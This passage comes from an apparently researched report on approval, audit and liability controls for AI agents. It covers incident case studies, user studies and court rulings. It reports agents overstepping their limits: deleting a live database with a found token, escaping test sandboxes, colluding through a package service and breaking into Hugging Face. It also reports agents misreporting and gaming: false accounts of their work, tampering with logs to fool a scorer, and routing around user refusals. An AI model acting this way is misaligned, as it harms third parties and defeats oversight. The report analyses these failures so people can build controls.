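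These are self-reports from volunteers, many of whom the researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media. The answers measure how people believe they use a control. The paid testers were different people doing different work, but their 13.6% success rate suggests that what people consider a careful reading of a request may not catch much.

In the survey, about 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. This is another reason to ask for approval only for serious actions.

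After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. An approval system usually applies a refusal to one action, but the person may have meant to rule out the whole approach. If a clerk at the manufacturer refuses a change of bank details, the software should therefore block every payment to the new account, including a one-off transfer that leaves the supplier's record unchanged.

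### 290 reports of mishandled files

Users also publicly report cases where approval fails. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents deleting, overwriting or leaking files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without asking.) Most of the reports came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. In 158 reports, someone had suffered confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet led to demonstrated harm.

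Problems with user review were a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not show what the action would do. Six reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. Reading the request more carefully would not reveal them, because they are in another file.

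The agents were unreliable sources of information about what had happened. In the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. Of the reports that covered recovery, 40% involved a loss that the user could not fully reverse.

Only 21 reports involved planted instructions, while in 130 the model took an action that did not match what the user wanted. That fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that agents exceed their instructions even without an attacker. But the reports may undercount planted instructions, which often make an agent leak data without the user noticing.

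None of these counts is a failure rate, which would require the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong. The gap matters even for a simple question, such as whether automatic approval is riskier than asking. Let a be the share of failures that happened under automatic approval and s the share of all sessions that used it. With F failures in N sessions, the failure rate is aF/(sN) with automatic approval and (1 − a)F/((1 − s)N) without it. Dividing the first by the second gives a relative risk of

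[a/(1 − a)] / [s/(1 − s)].

Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, or about 28%. The reports don't show what share of all sessions used it, so it is unclear whether sessions with automatic approval failed more often than the others. If 10% of sessions used it, they failed 3.4 times as often. If 25% did, which is the share of Claude Code sessions that start without permission requests, they failed about 1.1 times as often. If half did, they failed 0.4 times as often.

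The collection identifies ways in which approval fails, but it could not establish how much harm approval prevents even if we knew s. People who switched off the requests may be too embarrassed to report the result, and their sessions may run longer, with more chances for something to go wrong. Reviews that worked are also missing, since a user who refuses a harmful command has little reason to write about it.

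Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user has seen their effects. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the system held the changes for the user to reject. The manufacturer could similarly hold the day's payments until the clerk has seen every payee whose account number has changed.

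### What agents' records contain

When approval fails, the firm depends on its records. Nian and colleagues, who set out the five conditions for an audit, also looked for evidence of how well current software meets them. An automated scan of six prominent open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept a model's output without validating it.

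The scan examined code and did not measure what the projects log. Its findings may not be real flaws, and only 134 were in the highest confidence tier. Nian and colleagues argue that a project without basic security is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. They also surveyed existing tools and frameworks for more direct evidence, and found that only two of the approaches they reviewed protected records against tampering.

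Computing time is a poor excuse for not checking and recording an agent's tool calls. Nian and colleagues report on software that intercepts each call, checks it against a policy and produces signed, hash-chained records. Together these steps added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while the model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. That figure excludes the larger cost of paying people to read the records. It also excludes delays from many agents sharing one log, which slowed Jing's system considerably.

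Investigators can sometimes reconstruct part of what happened without a log. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's text, so that someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, 82% to 87% of the text was attributed correctly. In a harder test with every agent identifier removed, accuracy fell to between 22% and 24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. Somebody has to embed the pattern beforehand, and knowing which agent wrote a text may not reveal who made a payment.

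In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and control through chat apps. They copied the disk before and after each action and compared the copies to see what the agent had left behind.

| Investigator's question | What the disk contains |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Each tool call, with its details and result |
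| Did it act without a fresh request? | Records of scheduled tasks and of work passed to sub-agents |
| What was it able to do? | Current settings and some old copies, but no explicit history of the available tools |
| What information did it have? | Messages and memory files, but not the exact text the model received |
| Why did it act? | Often only a summary of the model's reasoning |

This record is fairly good evidence of what an agent did, but much weaker evidence of its authority to do it. OpenClaw also deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours. Those logs offer one of the few ways to detect tampering, because a tool call that appears in them but not in the transcript suggests that someone edited the transcript. The manufacturer would probably learn of the €48,000 fraud weeks later, when the real supplier complained about an unpaid invoice. By then only the transcript would be left,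 in an ordinary file that anyone with control of the user's account could change, as could an agent with permission to run commands there.

Records can also mislead an investigator without any tampering. When one OpenClaw agent delegates work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's transcript labels the instruction as coming from a "user", although no person wrote it. An investigator cannot settle a dispute by repeating the request, either. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for the same reminder more than once, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of standing instructions. They tested one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, so the details may differ on other versions or systems.

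### Tracing an agent from the outside

A supplier harmed by someone else's agent may not know whose agent it was. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, cites figures from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud. Among agents' visits to websites, 97.7% of those Arkose classified as legitimate carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented.

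Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to trace an agent to the account that pays for its model. It relies on the fact that many agents send what they read to a model on a vendor's servers, where the vendor logs it. The method has four steps:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body places a distinctive marker where the agent will read it, for example an unusual reference number in a reply, and notes the time.
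3. It asks model vendors to search their logs for the marker within a few moments of that time.
4. A vendor that finds a match identifies the account, and can warn the owner, suspend the account or respond to a legal request.

A reference number works well if the agent's owner is not trying to hide. In the tests with conversations and simulated hacking tasks, the search found every reference number that reached the model. An owner who wants to hide can have software reword everything before it reaches the model. Chocron and colleagues also tested combinations of features that survive rewording, such as a topic or a style of writing. They planted five features in a conversation and counted any three as a match. This recovered 96.4% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. Recovery fell to 19.2% when the owner knew the full list of possible features and rewrote each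 one they found.

If 100,000 conversations were active during the search, a 1.5% false-match rate would flag about 1,500 innocent ones. A stricter setting, which requires at least six of nine features to match, lowers this to about 200 but finds only 79% of the marked conversations. A match can identify a candidate for further investigation, but it is too weak on its own to justify a penalty.

No vendor is known to use the method yet, so the tests show only what it could do. It cannot trace an agent whose owner runs the model privately. It also works only if the agent reads something new, which is too late if the agent made one payment and stopped. The traced account may also belong to another victim whose credentials were stolen. Still, the method would raise the chance of tracing careless owners, who have no reason to disguise what their agents read, and liability depends heavily on that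 chance.

### Owners, shared accounts and second reviewers

Tracing an agent should be much easier inside a firm, but many firms seem to have given up the means to do it. Stojan quotes a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, on whether firms have controls that separate agents' identities. In it, 43% of organisations use shared accounts for their agents and 31% let agents act under a person's identity. The note also reports that 68% cannot reliably tell an agent's actions from a person's in their logs, which makes it hard to use those logs to establish who acted.

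These numbers are weak evidence. The note combines surveys that used different methods and were sponsored by security vendors, which benefit if firms feel unprepared. Its publisher describes it as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed. The same caution applies to Arkose's survey of 300 business leaders, in which only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. The survey measured confidence, which may be unfounded in a firm that has never tried to trace an incident.

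Shared accounts are a problem whatever the exact percentage. If the manufacturer's invoice agent and three clerks use one login, the software treats them as one user, so a rule that nobody may approve their own entry cannot work, and the audit trail cannot show which of them made or approved an entry.

Evidence on second reviewers is even thinner. Daniel Vaughan (2026), citing data that Raida and Hou collected from GitHub, writes that an agent's output is rarely reviewed by more than one developer. If so, the person who gives the agent its task is often the only one who checks the result. That person may catch mistakes but has little reason to report their own misuse of the agent.

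Some firms publish their rules for agents. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes settings that confine Codex to a sandbox and require approval before it contacts an unfamiliar website. This shows that OpenAI has these controls, but we would need a record of the requests, the refusals and what happened afterwards to learn whether staff use them well.

Testing its own controls would cost the manufacturer less than running a survey. It could pick ten of last month's payments at random and ask someone outside the accounts team to use only the records to find out who gave the agent its access, who approved each payment and what the approver saw at the time. If the records lack this information for three of the ten, they will probably be no more complete when a payment turns out to be fraudulent.

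## Case reports of authorization failures

Enough became public about three incidents in 2026 for outsiders to work out who could have stopped the harm. In April, a coding agent deleted a software company's live database. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. In October, thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by hijacking one of its AI tools.

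A case can prove that a failure is possible and show that a particular control was missing or did not work, but it cannot show how often the control succeeds. If an approval step stops 99 of every 100 harmful deletions, the 99 go unreported, and someone who reads about the hundredth may conclude that approval is useless. Readers can also overestimate a control. Even if every reported incident lacked a second approver, most agents that never caused an incident may have lacked one too. Any claim that another control would have changed the outcome is therefore partly conjecture, though the details of a case can make it more or less convincing.

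### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on 24 April 2026 the company's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using a token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database and its recent backups, and one request deleted both in nine seconds.

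This was overreach. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the agent's authority over the live system came entirely from the token, which allowed far more than PocketOS had realised. Railway's software did not ask anyone to confirm the deletion, according to the founder's account in Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Nobody had a chance to refuse the deletion, and it took nine seconds, which was too short a time to interrupt it.

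PocketOS and its customers bore the immediate loss. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some of those customers cannot operate without the software. Just as a weekend began, the company first had to use a three-month-old backup that lacked recent reservations and sign-ups. Railway later restored the lost data from off-site backups.

Some of what the public knows about the agent's reasons comes from its own written explanation, which Crane presents as a confession. The Verge cautions that a chatbot's account of itself can be wrong. A hosting company's log of the request is better evidence of what happened, because the agent does not write it.

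A second approver could well have prevented the deletion if Railway had held the request until a person confirmed it. But someone who believed the agent was working on the staging copy might have approved a request to delete a volume with an unfamiliar name, just as most of the paid testers in Anthropic's coding study approved clearly dangerous commands. A better audit trail would not have prevented the deletion, which took nine seconds. Clearer liability might have given Railway a reason to hold such requests, but PocketOS already had a strong reason to protect its database and did not know what the token could do.

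The off-site backup reduced the loss, and it is the only control whose effect is known. Restoring the data did not fix the cause. Fixing it would require narrower tokens, or a rule that the host keeps deleted volumes for a few days before erasing them.

### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents that broke into it were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it ran the test in isolated environments, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The agents had permission to attack their assigned targets and to install software packages through an internal service, which many of them accessed with the same credential. They did not have permission to reach the internet or communicate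 with each other.

No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some may have been impossible. Agents with unsolvable tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Three investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the package service as an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These 700 recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat.

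For OpenAI this was overreach. To Hugging Face it looked like credential theft, because the agents got in partly with users' credentials that they had found exposed online. OpenAI had several opportunities to stop the tests before that happened:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access |
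| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package service | A security alert led on-call staff to the test; they advised that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff discovered the break-in, rebuilt the service and removed the shared credential |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again through a different flaw | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests |
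| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16–21 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion; OpenAI traced it to its models and said so publicly |

The most instructive decision came on 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A monitor had raised the alarm and staff had found the right test, but they let it continue. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the significance of the message board when the service was rebuilt in July.

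A second person reviewing the on-call advice might have stopped the test, but that may not have been enough. In early July, OpenAI took the service offline, closed the flaw it knew about and restarted, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June and made the same repair, the intrusion might only have happened sooner. A second approver would probably have been more useful at the restart, to confirm that the agents could no longer get out or communicate by any route.

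OpenAI has some evidence about using an AI to approve each action. When it ran the reviewing model from its coding product on recordings of the incident, it found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording tested. The results are preliminary, OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the agents had not been trying to get past that reviewer.

Another test agent would have been a much worse choice. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. They were not a random sample, since most agents found the board while looking for ways to cheat, but their behavior shows how easily copies of a model can agree on something forbidden.

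### Two incomplete records

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the intrusion and used an AI model to reconstruct what the intruder had done and which credentials it had touched. The log did not show who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated on 16 July that the intruder was an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model.

OpenAI had records of its agents' activity but had not connected them to the intrusion. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

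OpenAI had the missing information, so comparing the two companies' records sooner would probably have helped, while a longer log at Hugging Face might not have. Requiring agents to carry an identifier could also have shortened the search, but agents that had already escaped their normal network controls might have sent traffic without it.

The agents also tampered with records of their own actions. METR found altered tool records in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All of the alterations were small-scale tests by agents trying to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These findings are hard to reconcile, and the METR investigators had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs. They spent six days on site and examined only a period OpenAI had defined and questions the two sides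 had agreed on. Until someone resolves the disagreement, the safe course is to keep a copy of the log where agents cannot reach it.

Early accounts of the incident contained mistakes. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) describes how Hugging Face later corrected its statements about how long the attack lasted and which outside parties took part. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

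Hugging Face suffered much of the immediate harm. The agents copied four of its private code repositories and some private data, and the company had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. The agents also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face contacted law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

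OpenAI had built the models, deployed them and given them their task, so responsibility did not have to be divided between a developer and a deployer. It was still unclear whether the law would make OpenAI pay. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* that nobody could yet say who was liable. Whether clearer liability would have changed OpenAI's decisions is conjecture. It probably would not have changed the decision on 27 June, because the alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network and staff may not have foreseen harm to anyone else. It might have mattered earlier, when OpenAI decided to run thousands of agents with a shared credential and reduced safeguards.

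### One misconfiguration, two companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that, across six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment, had left them connected to the internet.

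In four of the runs, an older model attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after recognising the system was real. In another run, a model published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran before the public registry's security system removed it about an hour later. In the sixth run, a newer model broke into a company's application but stopped when it realised the target was real.

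The models in these cases were largely doing what Anthropic had asked, so what happened does not fit neatly into theft, misdirection or overreach. But Anthropic had no right to authorize an attack on someone else's computers. An agent can therefore follow its instructions exactly and still act without authorization.

The audit trail contained the evidence Anthropic needed to identify the three incidents, but nobody had checked it before a review began on 23 July. Anthropic found all three by the next day, though the earliest incidents dated from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. The argument for better auditing is stronger here than in the other cases because all three incidents stemmed from the same misconfiguration. Promptly reading the first transcript and fixing the fault would probably have prevented the later break-ins.

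Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Case reports rarely include the number of uneventful runs, as this one does. The figure is still a poor guide to the rate among deployed agents, because the models had orders to attack, they lacked the safeguards that customers' models have, and four of the six runs came from a single exercise.

In August, Meta disclosed that its model had broken into another company's systems during a test, also in an environment run by Irregular. Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The incidents at Anthropic and Meta are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than two. Before Meta's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler had already cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that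 disclosures by two laboratories did not establish an industry pattern.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has since promised closer monitoring of test runs and stricter checks on contractors. In a letter to Meta, the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked how the company authorises tests with reduced safeguards, a question that applies to all three companies. A separation-of-duties rule would require someone outside the testing team to approve such tests after checking that the environment is closed.

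### Pauses and a new default at OpenAI

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced a broader pause in frontier training and moved resources to safety work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the intrusion and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's own framework.

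OpenAI also changed how it responds to alerts. Automated monitors now read the reasoning models write during training and tests, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is setting out which behaviours staff must escalate, who may stop a test and who may approve a restart.

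In June the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it, but under the new rules it should stop unless they can show that nothing is wrong. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An alert two weeks before the break-in had not been enough to prevent it, so the duty to pause probably matters more than the extra alert. That duty could weaken if most alerts turn out to be false and staff start to dismiss them out of habit, the way many users of coding agents approve requests.

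OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause shows that the company was willing to stop work over the kind of warning sign it had let pass in June, and that the earlier repairs had not closed every route to the internet. Nobody can tell whether the pause prevented another intrusion, because a prevented intrusion would leave no incident to report.

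Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it, though it describes a full safety case as an aspiration.

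OpenAI makes most of these decisions itself, and it loses time and money whenever it pauses. A committee of its foundation's board oversees its safety practices. The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that this oversight is not enough, and that someone the company neither chooses nor pays should check whether staff follow the 30-minute rule. METR took no payment for its investigation, but it agreed with OpenAI to leave out the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

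### The Binance theft

Attackers spent months getting into Binance. They used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the company's internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The FBI has blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Fadilpašić, 2026, *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance*). Unauthorised withdrawals on 29 October lasted nearly four hours and totalled $6.34 billion, of which $2.85 billion was later blocked (Radar Digital, 2026, *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview*).

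The theft combined two kinds of authorization failure. The attackers took over the computers of engineers who had access to Binance's wallets, which is close to credential theft, and they misdirected the AI tool. But the tool was only one step in a long operation, and the other steps would have worked much the same way a decade ago. The case is therefore better evidence about the danger of attackers gaining genuine access than about AI agents.

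A second approver would have helped only if the attackers could not also impersonate that person. They had compromised several engineers' computers, so they might have obtained both approvals even if every large withdrawal had required two wallet engineers. An approver on a separate network or an automatic limit on withdrawals would have been more likely to help. If the thieves took the money at a steady rate, which is unlikely, they took about $1.6 billion an hour, and a halt after 15 minutes would have limited the theft to about $400 million.

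A better record of the payments would probably not have changed much. Transfers on public blockchains leave a permanent record that anyone can read. Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports that the tracing firm Elliptic followed the money through 12,000 wallets and more than 40,000 transactions, and found no evidence that AI agents had made any of the decisions. Even so, about $3.5 billion remained out of reach. Tracing recovers money only if someone can freeze it before the thieves move it on. Better records of activity inside Binance during the preceding months, however, might have revealed the intruders before any money left.

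Binance seems to have borne most of the loss. It had replaced 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October, two days after the theft, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). A company that expects to repay its customers already has a strong reason to prevent theft, so clearer liability would probably have added little incentive. The threat of prison is also unlikely to deter hackers whose own government protects them.

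Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance afterwards rebuilt systems and revoked the affected engineers' credentials. Those steps remove the intruders' known access but would not stop another group from deceiving a different engineer.

### Agents that obey the wrong person

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set out to make agents fail for the sake of research, which nobody did in the three incidents. They set up six agents on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, and gave each one a computer, a chat account and, in most cases, email. Each agent had an owner with authority over it. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

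Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed sensitive information and accepted false claims of identity. Some passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. One agent that was supposed to protect a secret had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program and did not properly check that the secret was gone.

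In many of these cases of misdirection, someone simply gave the agent an order, without any hidden text, and the agent treated that person as its principal. Shapira and colleagues distinguish the identity a person displays in a chat from the authority they have. A display name is easy to change, so an agent that relies on it cannot reliably tell whose instructions it should follow.

The study also describes five failed attacks, which news reports rarely cover, including one in which an agent refused to help forge an email. But Shapira and colleagues chose the cases as illustrations and did not measure how often each kind of attack succeeded. The agents had unusually broad powers, including unrestricted command-line access and permission to rewrite their own instructions. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, neither of which is a current frontier model.

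Requiring the owner's approval would probably have stopped some of these failures, but only if the agent did not decide who the owner was. Suppose someone joins the manufacturer's chat under the purchasing manager's name and tells the invoice agent to pay an invoice that is on hold. If the agent decides whether the message is genuine, the approval step is no more reliable than the agent's judgment. The payment software should keep the hold until the manager logs in and removes it.

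## What courts, legislatures, regulators and insurers have done

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody could say who was legally liable. A few court rulings, several new or proposed laws and a federal investigation now partly clarify whom the law holds responsible for an agent. Most are too recent for anyone to have measured whether they reduce the harm agents do.

### A chatbot, a hiring tool and a shopping agent

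In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for its chatbot's incorrect statement about bereavement fares. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to a grandmother's funeral, that customers could claim the reduced fare after the trip. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission", found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only produced text, not an agent that could carry out transactions.

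In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that more than 100 employers rejected him after screening applicants with Workday's software, and that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the main claims proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday and so made it their legal agent. A vendor could then be directly liable (PYMNTS, *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?*, 2026), as well as the firm that uses its software. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

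*Amazon v. Perplexity* is closer to an authorization failure, because the two sides disagreed about whose permission an agent needs. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store. Perplexity chose not to have the assistant identify itself to Amazon as an AI agent, and without that identification Amazon could not block it as one. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that customers' permission was not enough without Amazon's.

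The appeals court cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned in three steps:

1. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. That means a person or a company. The assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it cannot break this law itself.
2. Perplexity could still be liable if it used the tool to enter Amazon's computers. But its servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The user's browser does, so it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help.
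3. Courts read an ambiguous criminal law narrowly. Under Amazon's reading, ordinary shoppers might face prosecution for helping Perplexity.

The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and sent the case back to the district judge. Smith did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable if it controlled the assistant more closely, or whether it could be liable under tort law, which covers negligence and similar wrongs. Amazon can still set terms of service for its customers. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), the court left its ruling in place in September.

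The court decided the case on who had accessed the site, so it never ruled on whose permission counts. Banks now face the same dispute. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) describes a personal agent that phoned a bank to file a complaint without authorization. The chief executive of JPMorgan Chase says the bank will not let in outside agents it has not vetted, while the White House adviser David Sacks says customers shared their data willingly.

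The ruling also means that the hacking law might apply to nobody when an agent exceeds its instructions, although no court has considered such a case. Suppose a shopper asks for a price and the assistant opens somebody else's account. On the court's reasoning, the shopper accessed the account, but not intentionally, and Perplexity may not have accessed anything.

### The intent problem in hacking law

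Intent is also the main obstacle to prosecuting anyone for the Hugging Face break-in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the published reports would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But no employee did those things, and *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that federal prosecutors have to show that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson he would not look to the current law for a charge.

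Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, disagrees. Kajunju thinks only the first company whose agents did this could plead ignorance, because every later one knows what its agents can do. This is a good argument that a company was reckless but a weaker one that it acted with intent, because a company may know that agents sometimes break out of tests without knowing that one is currently inside someone else's server. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) noted in *AI Gone Rogue* in August that no court had yet said how to measure intent when an agent does the hacking.

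A rule based on what people knew also gives companies a reason not to find out. OpenAI's staff saw an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue. If a prosecutor could use that alert to prove knowledge, a company that never set up alerts would be safer from prosecution than one that did. A rule based on what the company should have known avoids this problem.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives the bill's two liability standards, which are listed below with the other legal routes.

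| Legal route | What someone would have to prove | How it fits the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Current federal hacking law | A person or company intentionally accessed a computer without authorization | Poorly: no employee is known to have intended it |
| Proposed Act, operators | The operator knew its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage | Uncertain: staff knew of forbidden internet access, but perhaps not of any danger to outsiders |
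| Proposed Act, developers | The developer knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | Well: OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the dispute would be about safeguards |
| Negligence | A lack of reasonable care caused the harm | Fairly well, but a court would have to decide what care such a test requires |
| Strict liability, as Ohm proposes | An agent caused injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure | Poorly: the harm was to a company's data and servers |
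| Consumer protection law | The company treated consumers unfairly or misled them | Uncertain: the direct victim was another company |

Ohm thinks some existing laws could apply but would prefer a clearer one, because otherwise there will be "a lot of confusing case law" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). At the same hearing, Hawley described the aim as "if you break it, you pay for it." The bill is narrower than that because it concerns hacking, so it would not cover an agent that pays the wrong supplier from its own firm's account.

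Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a private group, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September over the Hugging Face incident, under the state's computer-access law. That law also covers anyone who knowingly "causes" a computer to be accessed without permission, which may fit a developer's conduct better than the federal wording does, but the group would still have to prove knowledge. The group is not asking for damages. It wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI told WIRED that the suit is "completely without merit", according to Liu. The order would forbid conduct that is already illegal, but OpenAI would have more to lose from a second incident if it also violated a court order.

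### Blaming the agent in California and Europe

California has ruled out the argument that Air Canada tried. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 does not create strict liability. A victim still has to prove the rest of the case, and a defendant may still argue that it took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was at fault. Suppose a planted email tricks the manufacturer's invoice agent into sending out the suppliers' account records. The manufacturer could not defend itself in a California court by saying that the agent acted autonomously, but it could blame the clerk who checked outgoing files, the developer whose model followed the email's instructions, or the criminal who sent it. If courts would have rejected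 the autonomy argument anyway, as the Canadian tribunal did, AB 316 mostly saves victims from having to argue against it.

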